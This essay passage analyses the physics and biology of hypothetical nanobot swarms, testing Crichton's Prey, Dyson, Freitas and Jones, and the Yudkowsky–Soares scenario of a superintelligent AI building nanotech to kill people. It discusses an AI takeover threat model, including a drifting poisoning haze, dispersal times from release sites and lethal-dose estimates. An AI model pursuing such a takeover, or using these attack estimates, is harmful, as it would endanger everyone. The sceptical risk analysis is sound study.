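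### The power needed to fly

At low Reynolds numbers, the drag on a sphere of radius *r* follows Stokes's law, *F* = 6π*ηrv*. The power needed to keep it moving is the force times the speed, or 6π*ηrv*². Dividing this by the sphere's volume, 4π*r*³/3, gives the power density:

*p* = 9*ηv*²/2*r*².

A flying nanobot needs four times the power density to double its speed, or to keep the same speed at half the radius. Its top speed at a given power density is therefore proportional to its radius.

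The viscosity of air is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ kilograms per metre per second, so a nanobot one micrometre across would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ watts per cubic metre to fly at 10 metres a second. This power density is about ten thousand times that of honeybee flight muscle and thirty times the most that Freitas expected proposed nanomachines to need. The table shows how fast a sphere could fly at lower power densities.

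| Power density (W/m³) | Sphere 1 micrometre across | Sphere 7 micrometres across, about as wide as a red blood cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 (typical human tissue cell) | 3 mm/s | 2.4 cm/s |
| 1 million (top of the biological range) | 5.5 cm/s | 39 cm/s |
| 3.4 million (honeybee flight muscle) | 10 cm/s | 70 cm/s |
| 1 billion (top of the range for proposed nanomachines) | 1.7 m/s | 10 m/s |

These speeds require all the power to go into overcoming drag. If only 10 per cent does, they fall to about a third, and with a propeller as inefficient as a bacterium's they fall to a tenth.

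Even a light breeze blows at two or three metres a second, so a nanobot with the power density of living tissue would go wherever the wind took it. It could hardly choose its own path indoors either, because people, doors and heating systems stir the air in a room at 1 to 10 centimetres a second, as Freitas notes. These currents differ from place to place, so they would also carry the machines in a swarm away from one another.

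Steering is difficult too, because the heat motion that jostles a small sphere also turns it. A sphere one micrometre across loses its heading in under a hundredth of a second. A nanobot flying at 5.5 centimetres a second would cover less than half a millimetre in that time. To fly straight, it would have to check and correct its direction more than a hundred times a second. A heavier machine with a long tail would turn less readily but would also have more drag.

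Staying in the air is easy by comparison. The diamond nanobot falls through still air at about a tenth of a millimetre a second, so a slight draught keeps it up. Freitas calculated that a slightly larger machine could hover on 0.00005 picowatts, far less than a living cell uses.

### Dyson's objections to *Prey*

In a 2003 review of *Prey* for The New York Review of Books, Freeman Dyson argued that the novel's nanobots move too fast for their size. They are small enough to swim through the capillaries of the lungs, yet they fly as fast as the narrator can run. Dyson wrote that air would be as thick to a nanobot the size of a red blood cell as molasses is to a person. He put a "generous upper limit" on its speed, in air or water, of a tenth of an inch per second. Since top speed is roughly proportional to length, he concluded that nanobots would have to be as large as insects to swarm like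 them.

Dyson's limit is about 2.5 millimetres a second. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas gave the highest feasible speed for a nanobot flying under its own power as about 10 metres a second, some four thousand times faster. Both used the same physics, and Dyson's rule that speed is proportional to length follows from the drag formula when power density is fixed. Dyson didn't say what power he assumed. But a sphere seven micrometres across, with the power density of an ordinary human cell and a propeller as inefficient as a bacterium's, would fly at 2.4 millimetres a second, almost exactly his figure.

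Freitas had calculated in *Nanomedicine* that a sphere two micrometres across, with 10 per cent efficient propulsion, would need about 10¹¹ watts per cubic metre to fly at 10 metres a second. That is more than twenty million times the power of a human cell, enough to account for nearly all of the difference between the two speeds. (Freitas's machine is smaller than Dyson's and has a better propeller, but these two differences roughly cancel.)

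Dyson's limit suits a swimmer but is too low for a machine designed to fly. Honeybee muscle supplies hundreds of times as much power as the tissue cell implied by his figure, and air is about 55 times less viscous than water. Freitas's 10 metres a second is even less realistic as a speed for pursuit. By his conservative figure for the energy in chemical fuel, a nanobot made entirely of fuel and using 10¹¹ watts per cubic metre would burn itself up in a tenth of a second, after travelling one metre.

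Dyson also objected to the swarm's solar power. He wrote that the sunlight falling on such small machines could not power their movements even if they used it with 100 per cent efficiency. This claim is easy to check. A sphere in sunlight of intensity *I* receives a power of *I*π*r*², and setting this equal to the drag power gives

*v* = √(*Ir*/6*η*).

In full sun, at 1,000 watts per square metre, a sphere the width of a red blood cell could reach about 5 metres a second, a good running pace. Dyson's objection is therefore wrong as he stated it, but it holds at realistic efficiencies. If the solar cells and propulsion are each 10 per cent efficient, the speed drops to around half a metre a second, and the narrator could escape at a walk. With a bacterium's propeller, it is less than 20 centimetres a second. Freitas assumed about 10 centimetres a second for solar-powered machines when he designed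 his net for catching aerovores. A dense swarm would be slower because the machines would shade one another.

A swarm could fly faster on the same power by clumping together. Freitas imagined a million nanobots, each two micrometres across, flying at 30 centimetres a second on a total of 0.4 milliwatts. To fly separately at 10 metres a second, they would need a thousand times as much power. If they packed themselves into a ball 0.2 millimetres across, they could reach that speed on the original 0.4 milliwatts.

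That ball would still need about 100 million watts per cubic metre, about thirty times the power density of bee muscle. By the same formulas, a ball with the power density of living things would have to be about two millimetres across to keep up with a runner. This supports Dyson's conclusion that the swarm would have to be made of insect-sized things. Forming such a ball would also make the engineering harder, because billions of machines that can each fly alone would have to lock together, share power and act as parts of a different flying machine.

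Yudkowsky's suggestion that his "bacteria" might join into tiny rockets or jets is a version of this idea. Freitas thought that very sophisticated replicators might reach 100 to 1,000 metres a second in large enough assemblies. Clumping doesn't break any law of physics, but a swarm of insect-sized clumps is visible, and people can shut a window or put up a net against it.

### Drifting around the world

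A swarm that only needs to spread can let the wind do most of the work. Freitas estimated the shortest time in which replicators could reach every part of the Earth's surface from *N* evenly spaced release sites:

*t* ≥ (1/*v*)√(4π*R*²/*N*).

*R* is the radius of the Earth. He set *v* to 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed, so he did not need to assume anything about engines.

| Release sites | Average distance between them | Shortest time to cover the Earth |
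|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 20 km | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 2 km | 200 seconds |

Starting from a hundred times as many sites cuts the travel time to a tenth, so Freitas concluded that travel time alone would not prevent a very fast attack. Travel time depends heavily on the wind. In still air, solar-powered fliers moving at 10 centimetres a second would take about seven years to cover the Earth from one site and nearly a month from 10,000 sites.

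The 30-day figure for one release site is a minimum, and probably far too short. It holds only if the wind carries the machines straight outwards in every direction. Real winds blow mostly east or west and keep changing, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres. More release sites would largely solve the problem, but somebody would have to bring the machines to them. Freitas suggested scattering replicators from fast aircraft. An attacker who used such aircraft, or thousands of unwitting travellers as carriers, would depend on ordinary transport as well as nanotechnology.

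Yudkowsky's replicators use the jet stream, which blows at 30 to 75 metres a second at altitudes of 9 to 16 kilometres. At that speed, a machine could circle the globe at middle latitudes in four to eleven days. Climbing 10 kilometres at 10 centimetres a second would take a little over a day, if the machine had power at night. Coming down could take much longer. Freitas calculated that a sphere two micrometres across would need 1.3 years to fall 10 kilometres through still air. Weather would bring many machines down sooner, and others could fly downwards. The route is therefore believable for a machine that can do everything else in the scenario.

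A drifting nanobot that had landed or been inhaled could not seek out another victim more than a short distance away. The more serious scenario, the poisoning attack that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, would not require the pursuit depicted in the novel, because a thin, even haze of nanobots would reach nearly everyone without having to locate them.

Blood would carry a nanobot around the body in about a minute, but travelling through solid tissue is far slower. Freitas calculated how many machines it would take to kill a person by drilling until they had destroyed a tenth of the body. He gave them onboard fuel and treated tissue as a million times as viscous as water. Killing in one second would take five trillion machines, each two micrometres across, with a total mass of about 45 grams. A milligram of them would take about 60 years. The time falls with the square of the dose, so a tenth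 of a gram would kill in two or three days. That is a large dose compared with a millionth of a gram of botulinum toxin, and an attacker who could build such machines would do better to have them release a poison.

### Microrobots that exist

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan have built the closest real machine to a nanobot that senses, computes and moves by itself. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip measuring 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, with solar cells, a thermometer, a processor, memory, four electrodes and no moving parts. The electrodes pass a current through the surrounding liquid. The current pushes charged particles, which drag the liquid with them, and the robot moves with the flow.

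The robot runs on about 100 nanowatts and swims at 3 to 5 micrometres a second, so it takes more than a minute to cover its own length. Propulsion uses about 60 of those nanowatts. Towing a sphere of similar size through water at the same speed would take roughly a billionth of that propulsion power, so the drag formula greatly overstates what a real microrobot can do. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that better circuits could make it up to ten times faster.

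In one experiment, the team programmed the robot to look for warmer water. It measured the temperature and compared it with the previous reading. It swam in an arc to explore if the water had become colder, and turned on the spot if the water had become warmer. When the team chilled its part of the bath, the robot swam until it reached a warmer area, and when they reversed the temperature difference, it swam back. Nobody steered it during the test, so this is a real, if very slow, example of a microscopic machine searching for something by itself.

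The robot makes its own decisions but depends on outside help for almost everything else. It works in a liquid bath, usually water with a little hydrogen peroxide, and needs at least 200 watts of light per square metre, which strong daylight can supply but ordinary room lighting can't. Users write its program on a computer and send it to the robot as flashes from an LED. A commercial chip factory makes the electronics, and the researchers add the electrodes and cut the robots free. More than half of the robots usually work. They can't make other robots, though they may eventually cost a penny each.

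Penn Engineering's press release about this work, *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), gives a speed of up to one body length per second. That figure matches an earlier, simpler device rather than the robot with the computer. *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that carried only solar cells and electrodes. These robots lasted more than a year in solution and survived drying out. They are heavier than water and slide along the bottom of the dish.

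The simpler robots did move as a swarm. They formed lines and triangles, three of them followed separate paths at the same time, and in another test they moved in a chain. But equipment outside the robots did all the coordinating. A camera watched the dish through a microscope, a computer found the robots in each picture and calculated where they should go, and a device that shapes light shone a separate pattern on each one to power its left or right motor. Even in the chain, the computer applied the rule that each robot should follow the one in front.

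Many other microrobots have even less on board. Lassiter and colleagues note that a lot of designs need magnetic coils or arrays of ultrasound transducers around the workspace. The outside field supplies the power and steering, so the robot itself can be very simple and much smaller than one with its own computer. But a field that covers the whole dish pushes on everything in it, so it is hard to send two robots in different directions. The robots also stop when they leave the apparatus. This is workable in a hospital, where the patient can lie inside the coils, but to use such robots on people outdoors, an attacker would have to surround them with the equipment without their noticing.

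Flying devices are much larger still. According to Freitas, engineers in Mainz flew a helicopter in 1997 that was three centimetres long and weighed 0.3 grams. It hovered at a height of 13 centimetres and landed safely. Engineers have since flown lighter robots with flapping wings, mostly powered through a thin wire. The parasitic wasp *Encarsia formosa* has a wingspan of 1.4 millimetres and weighs 25 millionths of a gram, about one twelve-thousandth as much as the Mainz helicopter, yet it carries its own fuel, eyes and brain. The wasp is evidence that free flight is possible at around a millimetre. That size is also close to the smallest at which wings can generate lift in the usual way. An attacker willing to use larger machines could choose small armed drones instead.

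### Seeing, remembering and signalling

A nanobot has to detect a person before it can hunt one. Eyes work badly at this size because light waves spread out when they pass through a small opening. With a lens one micrometre across, a point of green light blurs into a patch about 35 degrees wide. A standing adult more than about three metres away would appear smaller than this patch, so the nanobot would see at most a change in brightness.

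Crichton's engineers wanted their swarm to work as a camera, but combining a million blurred pictures reduces the noise without recovering the lost detail. To act as one large lens, the machines would have to compare the timing of the light waves reaching each of them and measure their own positions to within a fraction of a wavelength, a few tens of nanometres, while air currents carried them about. A swarm that had already surrounded its subject could capture more detail, because each machine would be close to some part of it.

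Chemical traces are easier to follow. Bacteria compare the current concentration of a nutrient with its level a moment ago. According to Purcell, their rule is roughly to keep swimming for longer when the concentration is rising. He argued that each run has to cover about 30 micrometres, because diffusion evens out any difference over shorter distances. A nanobot could use the same rule to follow carbon dioxide or body heat in still air. Wind would break up the trail, and the nanobot could not fly upwind along it anyway.

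Computing power is limited by present engineering, and physics allows much more. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot has about 500 bits of memory. Lassiter and colleagues think that a more advanced chip process could increase this nearly a hundredfold, if it didn't leak too much current. A nanobot one micrometre across has less than a millionth of the robot's volume, so even the improved memory, shrunk in proportion, would not hold a single bit. Yet *E. coli* stores about nine million bits in its DNA, in a cell only slightly larger than the nanobot. Nobody knows how to connect memory that dense to a fast computer, a sensor and a motor in so small a space.

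Machines that act together may also need to exchange messages, which the new robots can't do. A robot reports a temperature by wiggling in a coded pattern that somebody reads through a microscope. Lassiter and colleagues suggest that an outside controller could pass messages between robots, which would again put the coordination outside the swarm.

Nanobots have poor options for communicating with each other. Mobile phones use radio waves at least several centimetres long, which an antenna a micrometre long hardly picks up. Chemical signals work over very short distances, but the time they take grows with the square of the distance. In water, a small molecule takes about a tenth of a second to diffuse 10 micrometres, a quarter of an hour to diffuse a millimetre and more than a day to diffuse a centimetre.

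Designers of medical nanobots, including Hogg and Freitas, have looked at ultrasound instead. A nanobot can't produce low-frequency sound efficiently because it is much smaller than the wavelength. At one megahertz, the wavelength in tissue is about 1.5 millimetres, over a thousand times the size of the nanobot. At 100 megahertz it is 15 micrometres, which suits a nanobot much better, but tissue absorbs roughly two-thirds of the sound in every millimetre. Nanobots in a patient could therefore signal to near neighbours, which could pass the message on. Air absorbs high-frequency sound much more strongly than tissue does, so the trade-off would be worse for a flying swarm. Its members would also keep drifting in and out of range.

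A hunting swarm would need most of these abilities at once. Its machines would have to find the target, agree on its location and stay together while moving. A drifting swarm that poisons people would need very little coordination, because each machine could carry a timer and act alone.

Even a good timer isn't trivial to build. The robot from Pennsylvania and Michigan repeats its start-up routine every 60 seconds at 10°C and every 20 seconds at 40°C, so two such robots would soon be keeping different times if one was in a cold street and the other in a warm lung. But a nanobot inside the body would be at a steady temperature, and one outdoors could count days by the sunlight. The timers also would not have to be very accurate. If they were wrong by several hours after a month, the first deaths would give everyone else several hours' warning, but almost all of them would already have inhaled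 a machine.

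## Surviving outdoors and inside the body

A swarm that drifts and poisons people needs little control over its flight, but its machines have to last. If each one waits weeks for a timer to run out, it has to withstand sunlight, rain and dirt for that long and then survive inside a person. A grain of sand easily lasts that long outdoors, but a machine with gears, pumps and reactive tools is more delicate, and one only a micrometre across can lose little material before it fails.

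### Surface attraction

Solid objects attract each other at very short range through van der Waals forces, which come from the shifting electric charges in their atoms. Two equal spheres of radius *r*, separated by a narrow gap *D*, attract with a force of

*F* = *Ar*/12*D*².

*A*, the Hamaker constant, depends on the materials. A middling value for solids is 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and 0.3 nanometres is a reasonable gap for surfaces in contact. With these values, two touching spheres one micrometre across attract with about 5 × 10⁻⁸ newtons. A diamond sphere of that size weighs 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, so the attraction is about two and a half million times its weight. (Diamond's own constant, in air, is roughly three times higher.)

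For spheres a millimetre across, the same formula gives an attraction less than three times their weight. Real grains of that size hardly stick at all, because their rough surfaces touch at only a few points. Roughness would weaken the attraction on a nanobot too, but even if it touched a flat surface with a single bump ten nanometres in radius, the force would still be a hundred thousand times its weight. In damp air, a film of water can bridge the gap and pull several times harder than the van der Waals force, unless the surfaces repel water.

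Thermal motion will not shake the two spheres apart, since separating them takes thousands of times its typical energy. A nanobot running on 10 picowatts uses that much energy in about a microsecond, so it would have enough energy to free itself, but it would struggle to find something to push with that isn't also stuck. It would be better to prevent close contact with a soft coating. Keeping the surfaces three nanometres apart would cut the force to a hundredth.

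Jones (2004) wrote in *The future of nanotechnology* that a tiny submarine in the bloodstream would probably stick to the first surface it touched. In the air, the nanobots in a thin swarm would rarely stick to one another because they would almost never meet. But a nanobot that brushed against a leaf or a wall would probably stay there.

### Dust, corrosion and sunlight

Dust would stick to the nanobot as well. City air contains about 10,000 particles per cubic centimetre, most of them smaller than a tenth of a micrometre. If they were all that size, a drifting nanobot would collide with one every five or six hours. After a month they would cover about a third of its surface, which could block an air intake or shade a solar cell. Over the open ocean, the same coating would take years to form. Rain usually washes particles this small out of the lower atmosphere within a week or two, though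 a nanobot high in the jet stream could stay up longer.

Diamond hardly reacts with air or water at ordinary temperatures. Freitas (2003), in *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, cites a test in which diamond-coated stents released no detectable metal during 96 hours in human plasma. Metal parts are much more vulnerable, as bhauth points out. Aluminium in air grows an oxide film a few nanometres thick, which protects a saucepan but would use up much of the metal in an axle ten nanometres thick. If a machine built with aluminium one atom at a time, each atom would oxidise before the next one covered it, and the finished part would be oxide throughout.

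This argument is good against metal nanobots but weak against diamond ones. Still, even a diamond machine may need something that conducts electricity. Drexler's electric motor, for example, works by moving charge between two different conductors. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on Soft Machines, Richard Jones noted that Drexler had only outlined the motor and that metals would probably make its surfaces unstable. Graphene or specially treated diamond might replace the metal, but someone would have to work out the design atom by atom.

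Ultraviolet light can break chemical bonds directly. At a wavelength of 300 nanometres, a photon carries about 0.66 attojoules, slightly more than it takes to break a bond between two carbon atoms. Under a clear midday sun, between one and two million photons of roughly this energy would strike a one-micrometre sphere every second. Pure diamond is transparent to these photons, but graphite absorbs light, and a solar cell has to absorb light to work.

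In most materials, nearly all the absorbed energy turns into heat. If only one photon in a billion broke a bond, the machine would still lose a bond about every ten minutes in strong sun. It has some 90 billion atoms, so most of these losses would be harmless, but a single one might ruin a bearing or a tool. Freitas gave his aerovores their graphite shield for this reason. Natural radioactivity matters much less, since it would hit any given nanobot at ground level only once every few decades.

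Nobody knows the real rate of damage. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, which Freitas and Merkle last revised in 2024, still calls for studies of how light and radiation affect diamond-like machinery.

### Would the moving parts keep moving?

Jones's main objections concern the machinery itself and would apply even in good weather. He doubts that small, oddly shaped pieces of diamond would keep their shape, because atoms at a bare surface have too few neighbours and often shift and bond to one another. Software for drawing molecular gears treats a part as stable if each atom has the right number of bonds at roughly the right lengths and angles, but experiments on real surfaces often contradict this. Some small diamond clusters, for instance, are most stable with a coating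 of graphite-like carbon, and gear teeth that rearranged this way might no longer mesh.

This objection is strongest for bare surfaces. Adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms with hydrogen on the outside, melts at about 270°C and solidifies again without turning into graphite. A designer could cap most of a nanobot with hydrogen in the same way. But the tools that build things have to be bare while they work, and bending a bearing into a tight ring strains its bonds. The Nanofactory Collaboration accepted the problem and added Jones's questions to its list, along with the suggestion that some rearrangements might be harmless or reversible.

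Jones also thinks heat could spoil a complicated mechanism. He accepts Drexler's calculation that a stiff arm can hold its tip steady to within less than an atom's width. In a real machine, though, the arm's mounting shakes too, whereas simulations usually fix some atoms in place.

If the heat-driven movements of a machine's parts are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares. Drexler's arm wobbles by about 0.013 nanometres, and Freitas and Merkle calculated about 0.02 nanometres for the wall of a small diamond box that might hold such an arm. The combined wobble is 0.024 nanometres, well within the 0.1 that Drexler allows for placing molecules. It would take about 25 supports as shaky as that wall, each mounted on the one before, to reach that limit. Long levers would reach it sooner because they magnify small tilts. Heat therefore limits how a machine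 can be laid out, but on these figures it doesn't rule out a compact one.

Friction is harder to judge. Engineers who shrink silicon machines often find that the parts seize up. In a letter to the magazine Physics World, Drexler replied that ignoring surface forces in molecular engineering would be like ignoring gravity in aeronautics, and that *Nanosystems* predicts very low friction between smooth diamond surfaces. In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones agreed that nobody who had read the book could think Drexler was unaware of the problem.

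He still thought that Drexler had underestimated friction, because the estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low wherever he could compare them with detailed simulations. The Collaboration responds by citing experiments in which sheets of graphite slid over each other with almost no friction because their atoms did not line up. Both findings can be true, since one pair of surfaces may slide easily while others in the same machine do not.

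Jones's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum said that nobody knew whether complex, rigid machines could survive at the scale of tiny medical robots. The magazine's contents page advertised the article with the claim that such robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* noted that the article did not say this. Jones had written in 2004 that Drexler's approach broke no physical law as far as he could see, though he thought it the least likely to deliver results. He wants engineers to copy cells, which tolerate heat and stickiness by using both to assemble and move their parts.

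In *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines), Jones saw little progress on the six challenges he had set out twenty years earlier. CBN's experiments with carbon on silicon have since helped with one of them, the lack of a practical way to start building, but they did not test whether a finished machine would run.

### A sealed, dry interior

Proponents usually answer the problems of dirt, water and oxygen by proposing to keep the delicate parts in an empty box. bhauth objects that without water the parts would clump together. In a living cell, water and the charges on molecules help keep proteins apart, and the proteins reach one another by drifting. Loose parts in a dry box would stick to each other and to the walls. This would kill a dried-out cell, but Drexler's machines work more like clocks, with each part on its own axle or support, so loose parts would be a problem mainly while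 the machine was assembling something.

A very small box is also easy to keep empty. The Collaboration estimates that in a good laboratory vacuum, at a billionth of a torr, a reactive spot would last about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule spoiled it. But at that pressure, a box one micrometre on each side would have only about a one-in-30,000 chance of containing a gas molecule at any moment. The walls can also be thin. Freitas and Merkle calculated that a diamond wall 10 nanometres thick and 110 nanometres across would bend by only 0.004 nanometres under three atmospheres of pressure. However, their box floats in liquid octane, an ingredient of petrol, which is far cleaner than a puddle or a lung.

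A replicator has to take in raw materials and get rid of waste, so its wall needs openings, and Jones remarks that in vacuum experiments the openings cause all the problems. A hole one nanometre wide would admit about two billion air molecules a second, enough to fill a box of one cubic micrometre in about a hundredth of a second.

Drexler's solution is the sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets around its rim. Each pocket is shaped to hold one kind of molecule. It picks up a molecule on the outside, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the inside. Freitas describes a version with 12 pockets and about 100,000 atoms, which spins 86,000 times a second and delivers a million molecules a second. Several rotors in a row would remove more impurities at each stage. He calculated that no more than five stages would be needed to reduce them to fewer than one molecule in ten billion.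 A cubic micrometre holds about ten billion small molecules.

That would be enough for a machine that fills a tank once. A replicator has to import much more. The one-micrometre diamond cube needs about 90 billion carbon pairs, so if each pair came in as one molecule, around nine unwanted molecules would get into every copy. Drexler proposed longer cascades with fewer than one impurity in 10¹⁵, which would let an unwanted molecule into only about one copy in 11,000. One reader of Jones's challenges suggested aiming for "six sigma", a factory quality standard that usually means 3.4 errors per million, which would let some 300,000 unwanted molecules into each copy.

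bhauth argues that the pumps would inevitably leak and that keeping up a vacuum would take too much energy to compete with living cells. On Freitas's figures, leakage is the more serious worry. Each stage would use no more than 0.04 attojoules per molecule, or about 1 per cent of the energy that Drexler allowed for building the cube. That is the theoretical minimum for a perfectly efficient pump, so a real one would use more, but there is a lot of room.

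No one knows whether such a pump can be made from rigid materials. Drexler pointed to the pumps in cell membranes, but Jones replied that these work because they are flexible, and that they need not be perfect. A cell survives if its calcium pump sometimes moves the wrong ion. Perfect exclusion is impossible even in theory, because the energy needed to remove impurities grows without limit as their concentration approaches zero. In its list, the Collaboration asks for a pump that excludes oxygen and water with "nearly 100%" efficiency, and nobody has yet published a complete, tested design for one.

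The finished copy also has to get out of the machine that made it, though the two are the same size. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's smallest design, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, as an "extruding brick". As the name suggests, the machine would push its product out through an opening, and a seal would have to slide along the product without letting air in. A factory could avoid most of this problem by working in a clean vessel, but a replicator working outdoors has to solve it with every copy.

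### The cost of toughness in living things

Some soil bacteria survive drought, heat and strong sunlight by forming spores. A spore holds the cell's DNA in a partly dried core inside several tough layers, and it can last for years or decades. Making one takes hours, in which a well-fed bacterium could have divided many times. The spore doesn't feed or grow until water and food return, and it has to shed its protection to start growing again. Yudkowsky's nanobot would have to be tough and multiply at the same time.

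Diatoms, algae with shells of silica glass, combine the two better. They carry out about a fifth of the world's photosynthesis, so a hard shell doesn't stop an organism from thriving. But the shell can't stretch. When a diatom divides, each daughter keeps half of the old shell and grows a new half that fits inside it. In many species, one line of daughters therefore gets smaller with each generation until sexual reproduction restores the original size. Diatoms also stop growing when the water runs out of dissolved silicon.

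bhauth asks how a nanobot with a diamond shell could copy itself, when there is no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures. Diatoms suggest an answer, which is to leave the old shell alone and build a new one, although they also need openings in the glass to take in food and let out waste.

Most living things survive by repairing themselves. A human cell mends tens of thousands of faults in its DNA every day and constantly replaces worn proteins. A nanobot could carry repair machinery, spare parts or a shield, but any of these would take up space and require material, as the aerovore's shield does.

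### Inside the body

A nanobot that lands on a person's skin is on a layer of dead cells, 10 to 20 micrometres deep in most places, with fats filling the narrow gaps between them. A rigid particle a micrometre across mostly stays on top unless the skin is broken. The lungs are less well protected, because the wall between air and blood is in places thinner than the nanobot. But mucus lines the airways and traps particles, and tiny hairs sweep it up to the throat. Deeper in, immune cells called macrophages, many times larger than the nanobot, swallow particles that get past the mucus.

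In the blood, proteins stick to almost any foreign surface within minutes. Jones expected them to clog a diamond machine's valves and provoke the body's defences. In a discussion on Soft Machines, a reader replied that Freitas's artificial red cell has to exchange only oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose, whose molecules are much smaller than proteins, so a soft coating could keep proteins out and let the useful molecules through. Freitas had also suggested mechanical scrapers. A coating would reduce sticking too, so it is probably the best answer available, but ordinary filter membranes clog despite similar precautions.

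Researchers have studied how proteins settle on diamond only since 1995, when, according to Freitas, a team first measured this for the clotting protein fibrinogen. He accepts that the amount of protein on a surface affects how cells and blood react. He also notes that a given mass of machines collects more protein if the machines are smaller, because their total surface area is larger.

Freitas nevertheless gives reasons to think that the immune system might overlook much of a nanobot. Most responses by T cells, which direct the body's more specialised defences, begin when other immune cells cut a foreign protein into pieces and display them. Nothing in the body can cut up diamond, so a diamond surface may not trigger these responses. He also argues that macrophages should not be able to recognise the pockets of a rapidly spinning rotor set deep in an unreactive surface.

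Biosecurity researchers make a related argument about living things. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that bacteria made of mirror-image molecules might escape many immune defences, which evolved to recognise molecules of the usual handedness. Nobody has made such a bacterium, so the warning is based on what scientists know about mirror-image molecules.

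The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because macrophages do not need to recognise a material to swallow it. They respond to the proteins that coat it, among other things. Tattoos last because macrophages in the skin swallow ink that they can't digest, and when those cells die, others take it up. Macrophages also try to swallow asbestos fibres, which they can neither digest nor remove, and the long inflammation that follows is part of what makes asbestos dangerous. They would probably respond to a diamond nanobot in the same way. Swallowing the nanobot would stop it from travelling but might not break it.

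Medical researchers have much experience with particles that the body removes too quickly. *Analysis of nanoparticle delivery to tumours* (Wilhelm et al., 2016) reviewed ten years of experiments, mostly in mice, and found that a median of 0.7 per cent of the injected particles reached the tumour. *Meta-analysis of nanoparticle distribution in tumors and major organs in tumor-bearing mice* (Chen et al., 2023) covered more studies and found 0.67 per cent. The liver collected more particles per gram than the other healthy organs.

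Price and colleagues (2020), in *A reanalysis of nanoparticle tumor delivery using classical pharmacokinetic metrics*, objected that this percentage depends heavily on tumour size. A 0.2-gram tumour makes up 1 per cent of a 20-gram mouse, so it would hold only 1 per cent of the particles even if they spread evenly through the animal. They preferred to compare the tumour's exposure to the drug over time with the blood's, and by that measure nanoparticles do much better.

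The low percentage is fair evidence against nanobots that are supposed to find one organ, although the particles in these experiments could not steer. It is weaker evidence against nanobots that only need to be somewhere in the body. Bacteria and viruses show that very small things can get past all these defences, but they do it with soft surfaces that evolve.

The closest things to medical nanobots in wide use are the fatty particles that carried RNA into cells in the covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech. Soft Machines traces them to research on delivering cancer drugs. They have no motors or rigid parts, and they work by breaking apart inside the cell. Patisiran, an earlier drug of the same kind, acts on the liver, where most such particles end up anyway.

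## Whether a superintelligent AI could remove the obstacles

Human researchers found the obstacles described so far and have failed to overcome most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this shows only what humans could do. They point out that every seventeenth-century aircraft design failed even though flight was possible. A superintelligence might solve in a year a problem that would take human chemists a century.

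A superintelligent AI could not change the laws of physics, so its nanobots would still need energy, give off heat and drift on the wind. But no known law forbids building the first machine, and most of the difficulties in doing so exist because nobody knows how. Whether an AI could overcome these quickly depends on how much of the missing knowledge it could get by thinking and how much would require experiments.

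### Thinking in place of experiments

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that working out such technology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge". They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they don't expect testing to take very long. Kraus picks out four methods the book gives for shortening the tests. The AI would simulate chemistry on computers and extract more information from existing data. It would also build devices with wide safety margins, so that they worked even where it was unsure of the details, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories and tools.

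Yudkowsky and Soares begin *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, by conceding that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

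They argue that a fast-thinking AI could also shorten the time spent on physical testing. It could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run in parallel, or combine several tests and untangle the results with extra analysis. To avoid waiting for technicians, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it planned to test, or one that took instructions by radio. If it had ten guesses about how something worked, it might build a device that would function whichever guess was right.

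Human scientists already do some of this, but the radio-controlled bacterium would need a research programme of its own. Preparing for every possibility also quickly becomes harder as the number of uncertain features grows. Ten guesses about one feature are manageable, but twenty features with two possibilities each give over a million combinations. One device could cover them all only if it could deal with each feature separately.

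The historical examples on the same page are mixed. Einstein's general relativity was not tested on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say the wait held up no real progress. This example is close to the best case for their argument, because a planet's orbit depends on very few quantities and astronomers had measured them well. A nanobot would have billions of atoms, mostly in arrangements that nobody has made or measured.

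Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of researchers who kept working on whatever was slowing them down. The project finished two years early, and most of the mapping took place in the last two years. But it still took thirteen years, because people first had to develop the faster machines. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention space probes, which engineers prepare with great care because launching another is so expensive. However, engineers test a probe's parts thoroughly on the ground, and Kraus notes that the book also cites probes as machines whose defects often appear only after launch.

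Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example in their supplement, Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturisation. Feynman, a physicist, worked out by calculation alone that all the information in the world's books would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, though nobody could then build anything like it. But by their figures, a modern memory card still stores several thousand times less in the same volume, after more than sixty years of work by one of the world's richest industries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to close such gaps much faster, though they concede that early smarter-than-human systems might not be able to build nanotechnology close to the physical limits.

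### What a computer can calculate

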